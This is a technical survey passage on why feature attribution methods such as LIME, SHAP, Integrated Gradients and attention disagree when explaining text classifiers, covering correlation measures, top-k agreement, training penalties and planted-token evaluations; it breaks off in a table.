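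A short calculation shows how far this effect could lower tau in real texts. Suppose two methods agree exactly on which $m$ of $n$ words matter most, but order the words within each group at random. Every pair of one important and one unimportant word is concordant, and the remaining pairs cancel out on average, so the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = \frac{2m(n-m)}{n(n-1)}$$

If two methods rank the same ten important words first, in the same order, and order the other 169 tokens of a film review at random, their expected Kendall tau is 0.11. The mean tau between LIME and Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT's IMDb predictions is also 0.11, so a value this low is compatible with complete agreement on the ten words that matter.

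Random order among the unimportant words can explain less of the disagreement in short sentences. If two methods agreed on the top word of a 20-token sentence and ordered the rest at random, their expected tau would be 0.10. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT reach only 0.05 on DistilBERT's SST-2 predictions, which is too low for random order to explain if the methods usually agree on the top word.

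Neely and colleagues give a real example of the problem from SST-2. The heat maps of DistilBERT's attributions look similar, and almost every method except Integrated Gradients highlights "technically", yet the mean tau across all methods is 0.01. This supports their warning about rank correlation, but a heat map can also make methods look more similar than they are, because all small scores appear equally pale.

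Comparing a method with itself is a cleaner test of how scoring affects the result. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) examines attacks that change a text slightly to change its LIME explanation. An attack succeeds if the similarity between the old and new explanations falls below a threshold. When similarity was measured with Kendall's tau, nearly every attack succeeded on every dataset and at every threshold. The paper attributes this to LIME's own instability, since its random sampling reorders words even when the changes to the text have little effect. Two measures that give most of the weight to the top words had the opposite problem, registering few or no successful attacks except at the most lenient threshold.

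### Pearson instead of Kendall

Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's $r$ because it depends on the sizes of the scores, so reversing the order of several tiny scores has little effect. They compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, using complete test sets from four datasets and averaging over five training runs. They left out attention, as well as LIME, which would have taken too long to run on every text, so the results cover only methods that pass signals backward through the network.

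Pearson was higher than tau for every pair of methods except DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP in the BiLSTM, which score 1 on both measures. Jukić and colleagues see this as a sign that tau had harshly penalized minor differences. But the two measures have different scales, and Pearson is usually higher even when there are no unimportant words to cause trouble. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, they are related by

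$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2}\right)$$

If scores are normally distributed, a tau of 0.30 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.45. Attribution scores are not, so the formula only roughly indicates how much of the increase comes from the change of scale. The table applies it to DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, neither of which is built on the other. The SUBJ task is to decide whether a text about a film is subjective, and the TREC task is to decide whether a question is about a person or some other entity.

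| Model | Dataset | Measured tau | Pearson expected from tau | Measured Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | SUBJ | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| BiLSTM | SST-2 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| BiLSTM | TREC | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| BiLSTM | IMDb | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT | SUBJ | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT | TREC | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

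The change of scale explains almost all of the increase for the BiLSTM on SUBJ and SST-2. On IMDb the measured value is 0.17 higher than expected, which fits the idea that long texts with many unimportant words lower tau the most. For DistilBERT the difference is only 0.02 to 0.07.

DistilBERT's Pearson correlation, averaged over all six pairs of methods, is 0.28 to 0.36 depending on the dataset, while its tau is 0.15 to 0.18. Without the two pairs of closely related methods, the Pearson average falls to between 0.20 and 0.27. The corresponding range for the BiLSTM is 0.32 to 0.60. Neely and colleagues also calculated Pearson and Spearman correlations in their own experiments, and report that the results were similar to those for tau.

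Pearson can also overstate agreement. If the six small scores in each row of the seven-word example were five times larger, "is" would score 0.30 with method A and 0.05 with method B, and "The" would score the reverse. A user would probably care about differences of that size, but Pearson would fall only from 0.99 to 0.82 because "great" still dominates, even though it would be −1 for the other six words alone.

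Pearson correlation can also understate how well two rankings agree. The scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 rank four words in the same order as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, but the correlation between the two lists is again 0.82. This could matter for attention, because the softmax stretches the differences between the underlying scores.

In interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 24 of 25 data scientists said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. Pearson correlation avoids part of this problem, since multiplying all of a method's scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves it unchanged. It does not correct for one method exaggerating large scores more than another.

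Cosine similarity is a riskier choice because it can be high even when two attributions are unrelated. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention weights in an image model with two gradient-based attributions on 10,000 images. Most images had a Kendall's tau of about 0.05 but a cosine similarity above 0.7. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because none of the numbers is negative. Pearson correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's mean.

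### How many words to compare

Top-k agreement ignores the unimportant words, but the score depends on the researcher's choice of $k$. In the seven-word example, the same attributions give 100% agreement for the top word, 50% for the top two, 33% for the top three, 25% for the top four, 60% for the top five and 100% for all seven.

*PLEX* (2025), which proposes an attribution method that doesn't need perturbations, found a similar pattern when comparing it with LIME on emotion detection. The two methods chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time. The overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose steadily for longer lists. The paper interprets this rise as growing agreement on the broader set of important words. However, some rise is inevitable because any two lists fully overlap once they include every word in the sentence.

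Two random rankings of $n$ words share, on average, $k/n$ of their top $k$. Krishna and colleagues compare the top 11 of about 44 words, so chance agreement is about 0.25. The 0.61 agreement they report between the gradient and gradient × input is therefore only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Chance alone would give a score of about 0.02 on the stricter rank agreement measure, so values just under 0.1 are low but still several times the chance level. A small change in ranking can also reduce the score to zero. If one method adds a new word at the top and otherwise keeps the other method's order, every shared word moves down one place. The two methods then share ten of their top 11 words, but their rank agreement is zero.

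Rank-biased overlap avoids a sharp cutoff by combining the top-$d$ agreement $A_d$ at every depth $d$:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights fall. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) uses this measure for text explanations because it changes more smoothly than the alternatives and gives some weight to words below the top few. The user still has to choose $p$, which is much like choosing $k$. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports Spearman, Kendall and rank-biased overlap. It ranks training examples instead of words, but reporting all three in a text study would also show whether a result depends on the measure.

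A fixed $k$ also ignores that sentences may differ in how many decisive words they contain. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) set $k$ from the attribution scores instead. They used e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators marked the words that justify each label, an average of about four per sentence pair. They trained DistilBERT ten times and analyzed the run whose attributions were closest to those of the others. They compared six attribution methods: LIME, Partition SHAP (a perturbation version of SHAP), and both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input.

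Their measure, agreement@k, is the average share of methods that select a token, taken over all tokens that at least one method selects. With two methods, it equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index of their selections. Its minimum is therefore 0.5, reached when the selections share no tokens, and a value of 0.61 corresponds to a Jaccard index of only 0.22.

At fixed values of $k$, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed best, especially for small $k$. Pairs that included gradient × input or the version of Integrated Gradients without multiplication agreed least. In Krishna and colleagues' LSTM, by contrast, the gradient methods agreed better with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP. The models, tasks and versions of SHAP all differ, so the cause is unclear. The way each study selects the top words may also contribute, because Kamp and colleagues take the highest scores, whereas Krishna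 and colleagues take the largest magnitudes and so include words that count strongly against the prediction.

Kamp and colleagues set the per-sentence $k$ by treating an attribution as a curve along the sentence and counting its peaks. A token is a peak if its score is higher than both neighbors' scores and the sentence's average. This selected an average of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients without multiplication. Agreement rose by at most 0.02 over a fixed $k$ of 4 for the two methods that agreed least with the others, and it didn't rise over a fixed $k$ above 5.

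Even that small gain may come from chance, since methods that highlight more words will share more of them. In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers tested this by randomly shuffling each method's scores within each text and comparing them with the originals. Integrated Gradients without multiplication had an agreement of 0.60 with its own shuffled scores, but only 0.58 to 0.59 with the other methods.

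### Different words of the same phrase

Two methods can also highlight the same part of a sentence but disagree about the token. For example, the tokenizer splits "unloading" into "un" and "loading", and each method may highlight a different half. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both explain the same output and score units of the same size.

*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), the follow-up study, examined this possibility with the same task, model and methods. It found that the methods tend to select different kinds of words. For gradient × input and both versions of Integrated Gradients, about 10% of the top four tokens were punctuation. LIME, Partition SHAP and the plain gradient tended to select kinds of words closer to those the human annotators chose. Of 36 statistical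 comparisons between the two groups, 25 showed a significant difference, while none of the comparisons within a group did.

Nearly every sentence in the data ends with a full stop, so the model is unlikely to use it as a clue to the label. Kamp and colleagues suggest that some methods find the approximate location of an important signal rather than the exact word.

Noun phrases such as "the ships" show the clearest pattern. The researchers looked at 1,963 two-word phrases of this kind in which the plain gradient, gradient × input, LIME and Partition SHAP had all selected at least one word. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them. In 899 of those, or 46%, gradient × input selected "the" or a similar word. Neither method often selected both words. Comparing the methods token by token counts many of these cases as disagreements, although a user would probably look at the same part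 of the sentence either way.

Kamp and colleagues therefore used a parser to split the texts into short phrases, and counted a phrase as selected if a method chose any of its tokens. With the per-sentence $k$, average agreement between pairs of methods rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases. They give chance levels of 0.54 and 0.57, so agreement would exceed chance by 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for phrases.

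That comparison makes phrases look better than they are. The chance levels are based on four selected tokens per text, but the per-sentence rule often selects more. The shuffled scores are a fairer baseline because the same rule is applied to them. Averaged over the six methods, their agreement with the original scores is about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Real agreement is only about 0.03 higher in each case, so most of the improvement from phrases comes from their higher chance level.

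Whether phrases are the right unit depends on the task. In "not bad", "not" reverses the meaning of "bad", and a score for the whole phrase would hide a disagreement about which word mattered. Kamp and colleagues warn that selecting a modifier instead of the main word can make a big difference in some tasks.

### Agreement left after better scoring

For the BiLSTM, the choice of measure can change the conclusion. On IMDb, a tau of 0.28 suggests weak agreement between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, but their Pearson correlation of 0.60 suggests they give high scores to many of the same words.

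DistilBERT is different because harmless reshuffling of unimportant words, though it may well occur, can't explain most of the disagreement there. One shared dominant word can push the Pearson correlation close to 1, so methods that agree on what matters most should score high. If some texts had a correlation near 1, like the seven-word example, and the rest averaged zero, an overall average of 0.36 would mean that only about a third of the texts were near 1. The average is even lower for methods that are not closely related.

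Kamp and colleagues' top-k results support this conclusion, with an exception. In 2024 they changed the peak rule so that a token had to exceed the average of the positive scores only, which brought the number of selected tokens closer to the number annotators selected. LIME and Partition SHAP then had an agreement of 0.81, compared with about 0.55 for shuffled scores, or a Jaccard index of 0.62 against a chance level of 0.10. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients without multiplication had an agreement of at most 0.58 with any other method, and their chance level was also 0.55.

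LIME and Partition SHAP agree strongly, but not all perturbation methods do. On some medical abstracts, the overlap between LIME and occlusion is near chance. The agreement between LIME and Partition SHAP is also weak evidence about attention, which neither Jukić and colleagues nor Kamp and colleagues compared with the other methods.

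## Whether the disagreement comes from the model or from the method

Even with better scoring, attribution methods disagree about DistilBERT's predictions. The model may be part of the cause. If some networks are harder to explain than others, changing how a network learns should make the methods agree more. The methods may also have biases, such as a tendency to pick the first word of a text, that have little to do with what the model learned.

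### Entangled hidden states

For each word in a text, a BiLSTM or transformer computes a hidden state, a vector that combines the word with information from its context. Jukić and colleagues suspect that this mixing, which they call entanglement, causes some of the disagreement. In recurrent models, the hidden states of a text are often very similar, so each one is more like a summary of the whole text than a representation of one word.

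Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, blame the training task, which rewards a classifier for getting the label right but not for preserving individual words. To show the effect, they fed a BiLSTM's hidden states to the final layer one at a time, as if each had all the attention. In one example sentence, most hidden states gave almost the same probability as the full model.

A two-word review shows what mixing does to attention explanations. Let $e_{\text{was}}$ and $e_{\text{waste}}$ be the embeddings of "was" and "waste", and suppose each hidden state takes a share $m$ from the other word:

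$$h_{\text{waste}} = (1-m)\,e_{\text{waste}} + m\,e_{\text{was}}, \qquad h_{\text{was}} = (1-m)\,e_{\text{was}} + m\,e_{\text{waste}}$$

If attention gives 0.9 to the position of "waste" and 0.1 to the position of "was", the embedding of "waste" has a total weight of $0.9(1-m) + 0.1m$, where $m$ is the share of each hidden state that comes from the other word's embedding. This weight is 0.9 with no mixing and 0.58 when $m = 0.4$. At $m = 0.5$ the two hidden states are identical, so the attention weights make no difference to the output.

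Mixing of this kind explains why attention disagrees with the other methods, but not why those methods disagree with each other. With fixed attention weights and a linear final layer, the output is linear in the embeddings for any $m$, so gradient × input, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros still agree. Mixing can make these three methods disagree only if it is nonlinear, as in LSTMs and transformers.

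### Two training penalties

Jukić and colleagues tested their hypothesis by adding either a conicity or a tying penalty to the usual training loss. Both penalties began as ways to make attention more faithful.

Conicity is the average cosine similarity between each hidden state $h_i$ and the mean of all $T$ hidden states in the text:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \cos\Big(h_i,\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j\Big)$$

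Conicity equals 1 if all the hidden states point in the same direction. If they have equal lengths and are mutually perpendicular, it equals $1/\sqrt{T}$, or about 0.07 for a film review of 179 tokens. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* reports a conicity of 0.69 for an ordinary LSTM on IMDb. Penalizing conicity spreads the hidden states apart.

Tying, which comes from two of the same researchers, Tutek and Šnajder, penalizes the squared distance between each hidden state and the embedding $e_i$ of the word at its position:

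$$\text{tying} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i - e_i \rVert^2$$

This also makes the hidden states differ from each other, because different words have different embeddings.

For each penalty, Jukić and colleagues chose the largest weight that kept the validation F1 score within three points of the ordinary model's. The table gives DistilBERT's results, with Pearson correlations averaged over all pairs of DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP.

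| Dataset | Agreement, no penalty | Agreement, conicity | Agreement, tying | F1, no penalty | F1, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| SST-2 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| TREC | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| IMDb | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Tying raises agreement on every dataset and lowers F1 by at most one point. In the BiLSTM, agreement rises from 0.52–0.72 to 0.80–0.93. However, the F1 scores come from the epoch with the best validation result, while the agreement scores come from the last epoch, so they may describe slightly different versions of a model.

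Conicity has almost no effect on DistilBERT for SST-2 and TREC, but the penalty may have been too weak on those datasets. Its weight was 0.1, the lowest value that Jukić and colleagues tried, compared with 5 on SUBJ and 1 on IMDb.

The averages include two pairs of closely related methods, so it matters which pairs improved. Even if tying brought both related pairs to a perfect correlation of 1, the other four pairs would have to average 0.40 to reach the overall SST-2 average of 0.60. Those four averaged only 0.20 without a penalty, so tying must have increased agreement between unrelated methods on SST-2. On IMDb the same calculation gives 0.27, which is what the four pairs averaged without a penalty, so the published average doesn't rule out that all the improvement came from the related pairs.

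The results also don't prove that entanglement was the cause, because tying changes other things too. Jukić and colleagues found that tying made DistilBERT less confident and its predictions more variable during training. Since the methods already agreed better on texts where the model was unsure, lower confidence could account for some of the increase in agreement.

### Why easy texts have the lowest agreement

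Jukić and colleagues found that methods agree less on texts that a model classifies easily than on harder ones. They checked each text's classification after each of five training epochs. A text counted as easy if the model was right all five times, ambiguous if it was right two or three times, and hard if it was never right. The table gives the average Pearson correlations, which seem to be for DistilBERT, judging by their level.

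| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard | Easy, tying | Ambiguous, tying | Hard, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| SST-2 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| TREC | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| IMDb | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

One proposed explanation is that an easy text contains a lot of redundant evidence, like a review with two negative words, either of which would be enough for the prediction. Small changes to such a text hardly affect the prediction, so the model's output is nearly flat around it and gradient-based methods have little to measure. Around an ambiguous text, the output is steep, so a small change to an important word clearly changes the prediction.

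A text's final representation tended to respond less to small changes in its embeddings when the model classified the text with confidence (a correlation of −0.39), and more when the model's predictions for it varied during training (0.46).

Local flatness seems to explain at most part of the low agreement on easy texts. Tying reduced the second correlation from 0.46 to 0.06, so the surface was no longer clearly steeper around texts with variable predictions. If flatness were the main cause, tying should also have narrowed the gap in agreement between easy and ambiguous texts. It did on SST-2, but the average gap over the four datasets only fell from 0.14 to 0.13. All four methods also compare the text with a reference input, which is how Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT cope with flat regions. Redundant evidence may still matter, since methods can divide credit differently between words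 that provide the same evidence.

### Attention after diversity training

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* applies the conicity penalty to LSTMs on a wide range of tasks and compares their attention weights with gradients. The average Pearson correlation between the two across 14 datasets rises from 0.54 to 0.76 with the penalty.

| Dataset | Correlation with gradients, ordinary LSTM | Correlation with gradients, conicity penalty | Accuracy, ordinary LSTM | Accuracy, conicity penalty |
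|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.71 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.55 | 0.79 | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Quora question pairs | 0.19 | 0.58 | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| bAbI 2 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 40.1% | 40.2% |
| CNN questions | 0.58 | 0.75 | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| SNLI | 0.58 | 0.51 | 78.2% | 77.0% |

SNLI is the only dataset where the correlation falls, and CNN has the largest loss of accuracy.

The paper also provides evidence that doesn't depend on agreement between attribution methods. Its experiments remove hidden states one by one, starting with those that have the highest attention weights, until the model's decision changes. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM's decision changes only after a large share of its hidden states has been removed, while the penalized model's decision changes much sooner. Shuffling the attention weights also has a larger effect on the penalized model. Both results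 suggest that its attention weights give a better ranking of the hidden states it uses.

Some of the changes concern plausibility instead. On Yelp, punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens. It receives 29% of the ordinary LSTM's attention but only 3% of the penalized model's. Human judges preferred the penalized model's attention maps for 72% of the Yelp reviews. That preference doesn't establish that the model ignores commas, because people may well find a map more convincing when commas aren't highlighted.

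### Training for agreement itself

Conicity and tying increase agreement only indirectly. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, put agreement into the training loss. For each training example, they compute the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and reward the model when the two attributions are similar:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\,\rho + (1-\mu)\,r\big]$$

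Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\rho$ and $r$ are the Spearman and Pearson correlations between the attributions, $\lambda$ sets the importance of agreement, and $\mu$ divides that importance between the two correlations. (The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, but training minimizes the loss, so higher correlations must reduce it.)

The tests of training for agreement used only tabular data, with six or seven features about bank customers, Californian housing or electricity, so they are not direct evidence about text. On the housing data, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients put 87% of feature pairs in the same order before this training and 96% after it. Agreement also rose between methods that were not part of the loss. For LIME and SmoothGrad, it increased from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%.

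Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between agreement and accuracy, though in one comparison on the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. All their retrained networks remained more accurate than a linear model. If they had not, the linear model would have been the simpler choice.

The retrained networks behave more like linear models, for which many attribution methods give the same result. But greater linearity alone does not explain why the methods agree more, because another set of networks, trained with a penalty on large parameters, became about as linear and showed almost no increase in agreement.

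Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the methods agreed only because the new loss made their attributions uninformative. They added random features that could not help the prediction, and counted how often a method ranked any of them in its top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened for 11.8% of predictions with ordinary training and 9.1% with training for agreement. The attributions therefore still separate useless features from useful ones. The test gives little evidence of whether they rank the useful features correctly, and Schwarzschild and colleagues say that agreement doesn't make a model inherently more interpretable.

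### A retrained model is a different model

All of these experiments change the model, so they cannot show which attributions of the original model were right. The film-review classifier from earlier, $f = a + 0.9b - 0.9ab + 0.3c$, makes the problem concrete. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients rank its words differently because "superb" ($a$) and "excellent" ($b$) are redundant. Suppose retraining turns it into

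$$g = 0.55a + 0.45b + 0.3c$$

If a score above 0.4 means a positive review, $f$ and $g$ classify all eight combinations of words identically. The methods agree perfectly on $g$. But deleting "excellent" from the full review lowers the score of $g$ by 0.45 and doesn't change the score of $f$. Anyone who used the attributions for $g$ to explain a decision by $f$ would be wrong about the effect of this deletion, and no accuracy test on those reviews would reveal the mistake.

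The example also supports the claim that the model matters, because the same two methods conflict on $f$ but agree on $g$. Still, two methods can conflict only if they treat the interaction between words differently.

Tying changes how real models work. In Tutek and Šnajder's BiLSTM, shuffling the attention weights lowered the F1 score on IMDb by 13 points with ordinary training and by 43 points with tying. They see the greater sensitivity as an advantage because fewer sets of attention weights lead to the same prediction. It also means that explanations of the tied model describe a different computation from the untied model's. An organization that deploys the tied model can use these explanations, but they don't help explain decisions its old model already made.

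Higher agreement does not necessarily mean greater faithfulness in the new model either. Training can also make explanations misleading. Pruthi and colleagues, whom Tutek and Šnajder cite, trained models to keep attention away from chosen words without losing accuracy. Tutek and Šnajder consider their own method an improvement but "by no means" foolproof. In preliminary tests with deeper LSTMs, its effect tended to shrink as they added layers, though not consistently.

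Retraining a model can change its attributions. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares text classifiers that have the same architecture, training data and training schedule but different random starting values. Their attributions rank the words differently even where the models make the same predictions. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) tests for the same effect in CamemBERT, a French language model, and contrasts it with a simpler classifier based on textual features. The simpler classifier is slightly less accurate, but its training always converges on the same solution, so its explanations stay the same.

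Two models that agree on a label may have reached it in different ways, so a difference in their attributions does not necessarily count against the attribution methods. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about small changes to a text that alter an attribution but not the predicted label. The model may really have reached the same label in a different way, and they point out that with only two labels, even completely random reasoning would give the same answer half the time.

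*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares attributions across ten BERT models with different random starting values. ALTI, a method that tracks how much each token's vector contributes from layer to layer, gives more similar attributions across the models than gradient-based methods do. Every method explained the same ten models, so this difference comes from the methods. The paper treats greater similarity as a strength, but if the models do reason differently, a faithful method should give them different attributions.

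### Models trained on random labels

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) looked for biases in the attribution methods themselves by training models on data with nothing to learn. Each text had 20 tokens in random order and a random label. One dataset used "table", "the" and full stops, another used only full stops and commas, and a third used a set of different punctuation marks. No token or position could help predict the label, so a method that kept highlighting the same position would seem biased.

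Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, on each dataset with ten different random seeds. They then applied Partition SHAP, LIME, the plain gradient, gradient × input, and Integrated Gradients with and without multiplication by the input. For each test text, they recorded only the token that each method ranked highest. They counted these tokens over 1,000 texts to get each method's distribution over the 20 positions, which shows position bias, and its distribution over the types of token, which shows what they call lexical bias.

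Their three measures compare such distributions using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

$$\text{cons}_a = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{r<s} \text{JS}\big(P_a^{(r)}, P_a^{(s)}\big), \qquad \text{agg}_a = \text{JS}(P_a, U), \qquad \text{attr}_a = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{b \neq a} \text{JS}(P_a, P_b)$$

Bias-cons compares method $a$ across the 45 pairs of random seeds, so a high value means the method's preferences depend on the seed. Bias-agg combines the ten runs into one distribution $P_a$ and compares it with a uniform distribution $U$, which represents no bias. Bias-attr compares $P_a$ with the distributions of the other five methods.

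For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, the plain gradient gave much more attribution to the first position in the text than to other positions. Integrated Gradients spread attribution more evenly across positions but gave more to full stops than to commas. The table shows which method had the highest Bias-attr for position for each dataset and model.

| Data | Model | Method furthest from the others | Its distance from the others | Its distance from uniform | Next-highest distance from uniform |
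|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | BERT | Plain gradient | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| "table", "the", full stop | ModernBERT | Plain gradient | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Full stops and commas | BERT | Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Full stops and commas | ModernBERT | Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Various punctuation | BERT | Plain gradient | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Various punctuation | ModernBERT | Partition SHAP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

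In all six cases, the method that differs most from the others is also furthest from the uniform distribution. The same is true for lexical bias in four of the six cases, and both exceptions involve full stops and commas, where the lexical biases are small.

### What the outlier result supports

Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an explanation unlike all the others is more likely to be unreliable. This gives some empirical support to the idea that agreement between methods can corroborate an explanation. But most methods could easily have shared a strong preference for the first position, and then an unbiased method would have been the outlier.

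Lower in the ranking, differing from the majority can be a sign of less bias. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, LIME is the second-furthest from the other methods, yet it is by far the closest to the uniform distribution, at 0.07. The same is true of Integrated Gradients without multiplication for BERT on the same data. The plain gradient is the outlier in five of the six cases, so the table is closer to repeated evidence about one method than to six independent confirmations of a rule.

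Random labels also don't guarantee that the models ignore position, only that position is useless for predicting the label. All the models performed at chance level, with F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.55, but their outputs could still depend on the first token because of pre-training or random starting values. In that case, a method that highlights the first token would be describing the model correctly. This is a serious possibility, because *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* found that attributions for an untrained model were more faithful than random scores.

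To check the faithfulness scores, Kamp and colleagues removed the top tokens and measured the change in the probability of the assigned label. The average change was close to zero, which they took as a sign that the model had not relied on any clue in the data. But because the labels are random, a token that strongly affects the output will raise the probability of the assigned label about as often as it lowers it. The average would be near zero even if the model depended heavily on that token, so the test cannot show whether the plain gradient's preference for certain positions is a mistake.

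Recording only the top token leaves out most of each attribution. Two methods could rank the same token first and disagree about the other 19, or disagree about the top token and agree on the rest. Kamp and colleagues expect more disagreement among the weaker tokens, but they did not measure it.

They also tried a task that models can learn, detecting whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, which were shown in all six orders. Each sentence appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased method should choose its top token equally often from the beginning, middle and end. BERT and ModernBERT both reached an F1 score above 0.98.

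The patterns were weaker on the causal and non-causal texts than on the artificial ones. On causal texts, the method furthest from the others again had the largest position bias for both models, but that method was now Integrated Gradients for BERT and Partition SHAP for ModernBERT instead of the plain gradient. On non-causal texts, the result was less clear for BERT, and the biases for ModernBERT were too small (0.01 to 0.03) to show much of a pattern. BERT's explanations leaned slightly toward the last sentence, as several had toward the end of the artificial texts. A preference that several methods share may well come from the model.

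Even the plain gradient's position bias depends on the model. On the various punctuation marks, its distance from uniform is 0.44 for BERT but only 0.05 for ModernBERT. Position bias measured on one model is therefore a poor predictor of how much the same method will distort explanations of another model.

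## Whether any one method can be shown to be right

Deciding which of two conflicting attributions is right requires an outside standard, and researchers have tried several. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists human judgments, gradients, changes in predicted probabilities, simpler surrogate models and the model's internal representations. It cites *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) as an example of using internal representations. These evaluations recommended different methods, so the choice of standard was contested too.

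Bastings and colleagues give an example from a BERT sentiment classifier. In one film review, the gradient norm gives "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient × input and LIME give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with a label can't tell from these scores whether the review supports that suspicion.

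### Planting a known answer

Bastings and colleagues get around the problem by training a model to rely on tokens they chose themselves. Their test has six steps:

1. Choose a rule that links certain tokens to a label. The tokens are invented ones, such as "#0" and "#1", that never occur in the original data.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy according to the rule. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
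3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data relies on the planted tokens.
5. Run each attribution method on test texts that contain planted tokens.
6. Count how many of the planted tokens each method ranks at the top.

Bastings and colleagues used three rules to determine the label. Under the single-token rule, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. Under the token-in-context rule, "#0" and "#1" count only if another special token is also in the text. Under the ordered-pair rule, both "#0" and "#1" are present, and the first one determines the label. For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some original texts without changing the label, so that the model could not learn to rely on a single token.

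The check in step 4 compares models trained on mixed data with models trained on the original data, using texts that all contain planted tokens. The mixed-data models scored at least 99.7%, while the original-data models scored 50%, which is chance level. So the other words in these texts don't predict the label, and a model can only get near 100% by using the planted tokens. On ordinary texts, learning the rule lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

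A model can reach high accuracy even if the other words still influence it. In a positive review with a token that means "negative", the praise may still raise the score without changing the label. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts where the planted tokens reverse the original label, and the results were very similar.

They score each method by its precision, the share of its top $k$ tokens that are planted, averaged over the test set $D$:

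$$\text{precision}@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)\,|}{k}$$

Here $k$ is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the others. This is top-k agreement between a method and a known answer, rather than between two methods. The mean rank is also reported, which is how far down the list a user has to read, on average, to find every planted token.

### Different winners on different models

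Bastings and colleagues tested a BiLSTM and BERT on SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. The table shows their precision values averaged over the three datasets. For Integrated Gradients and LIME, it uses the settings that worked best for each model.

| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
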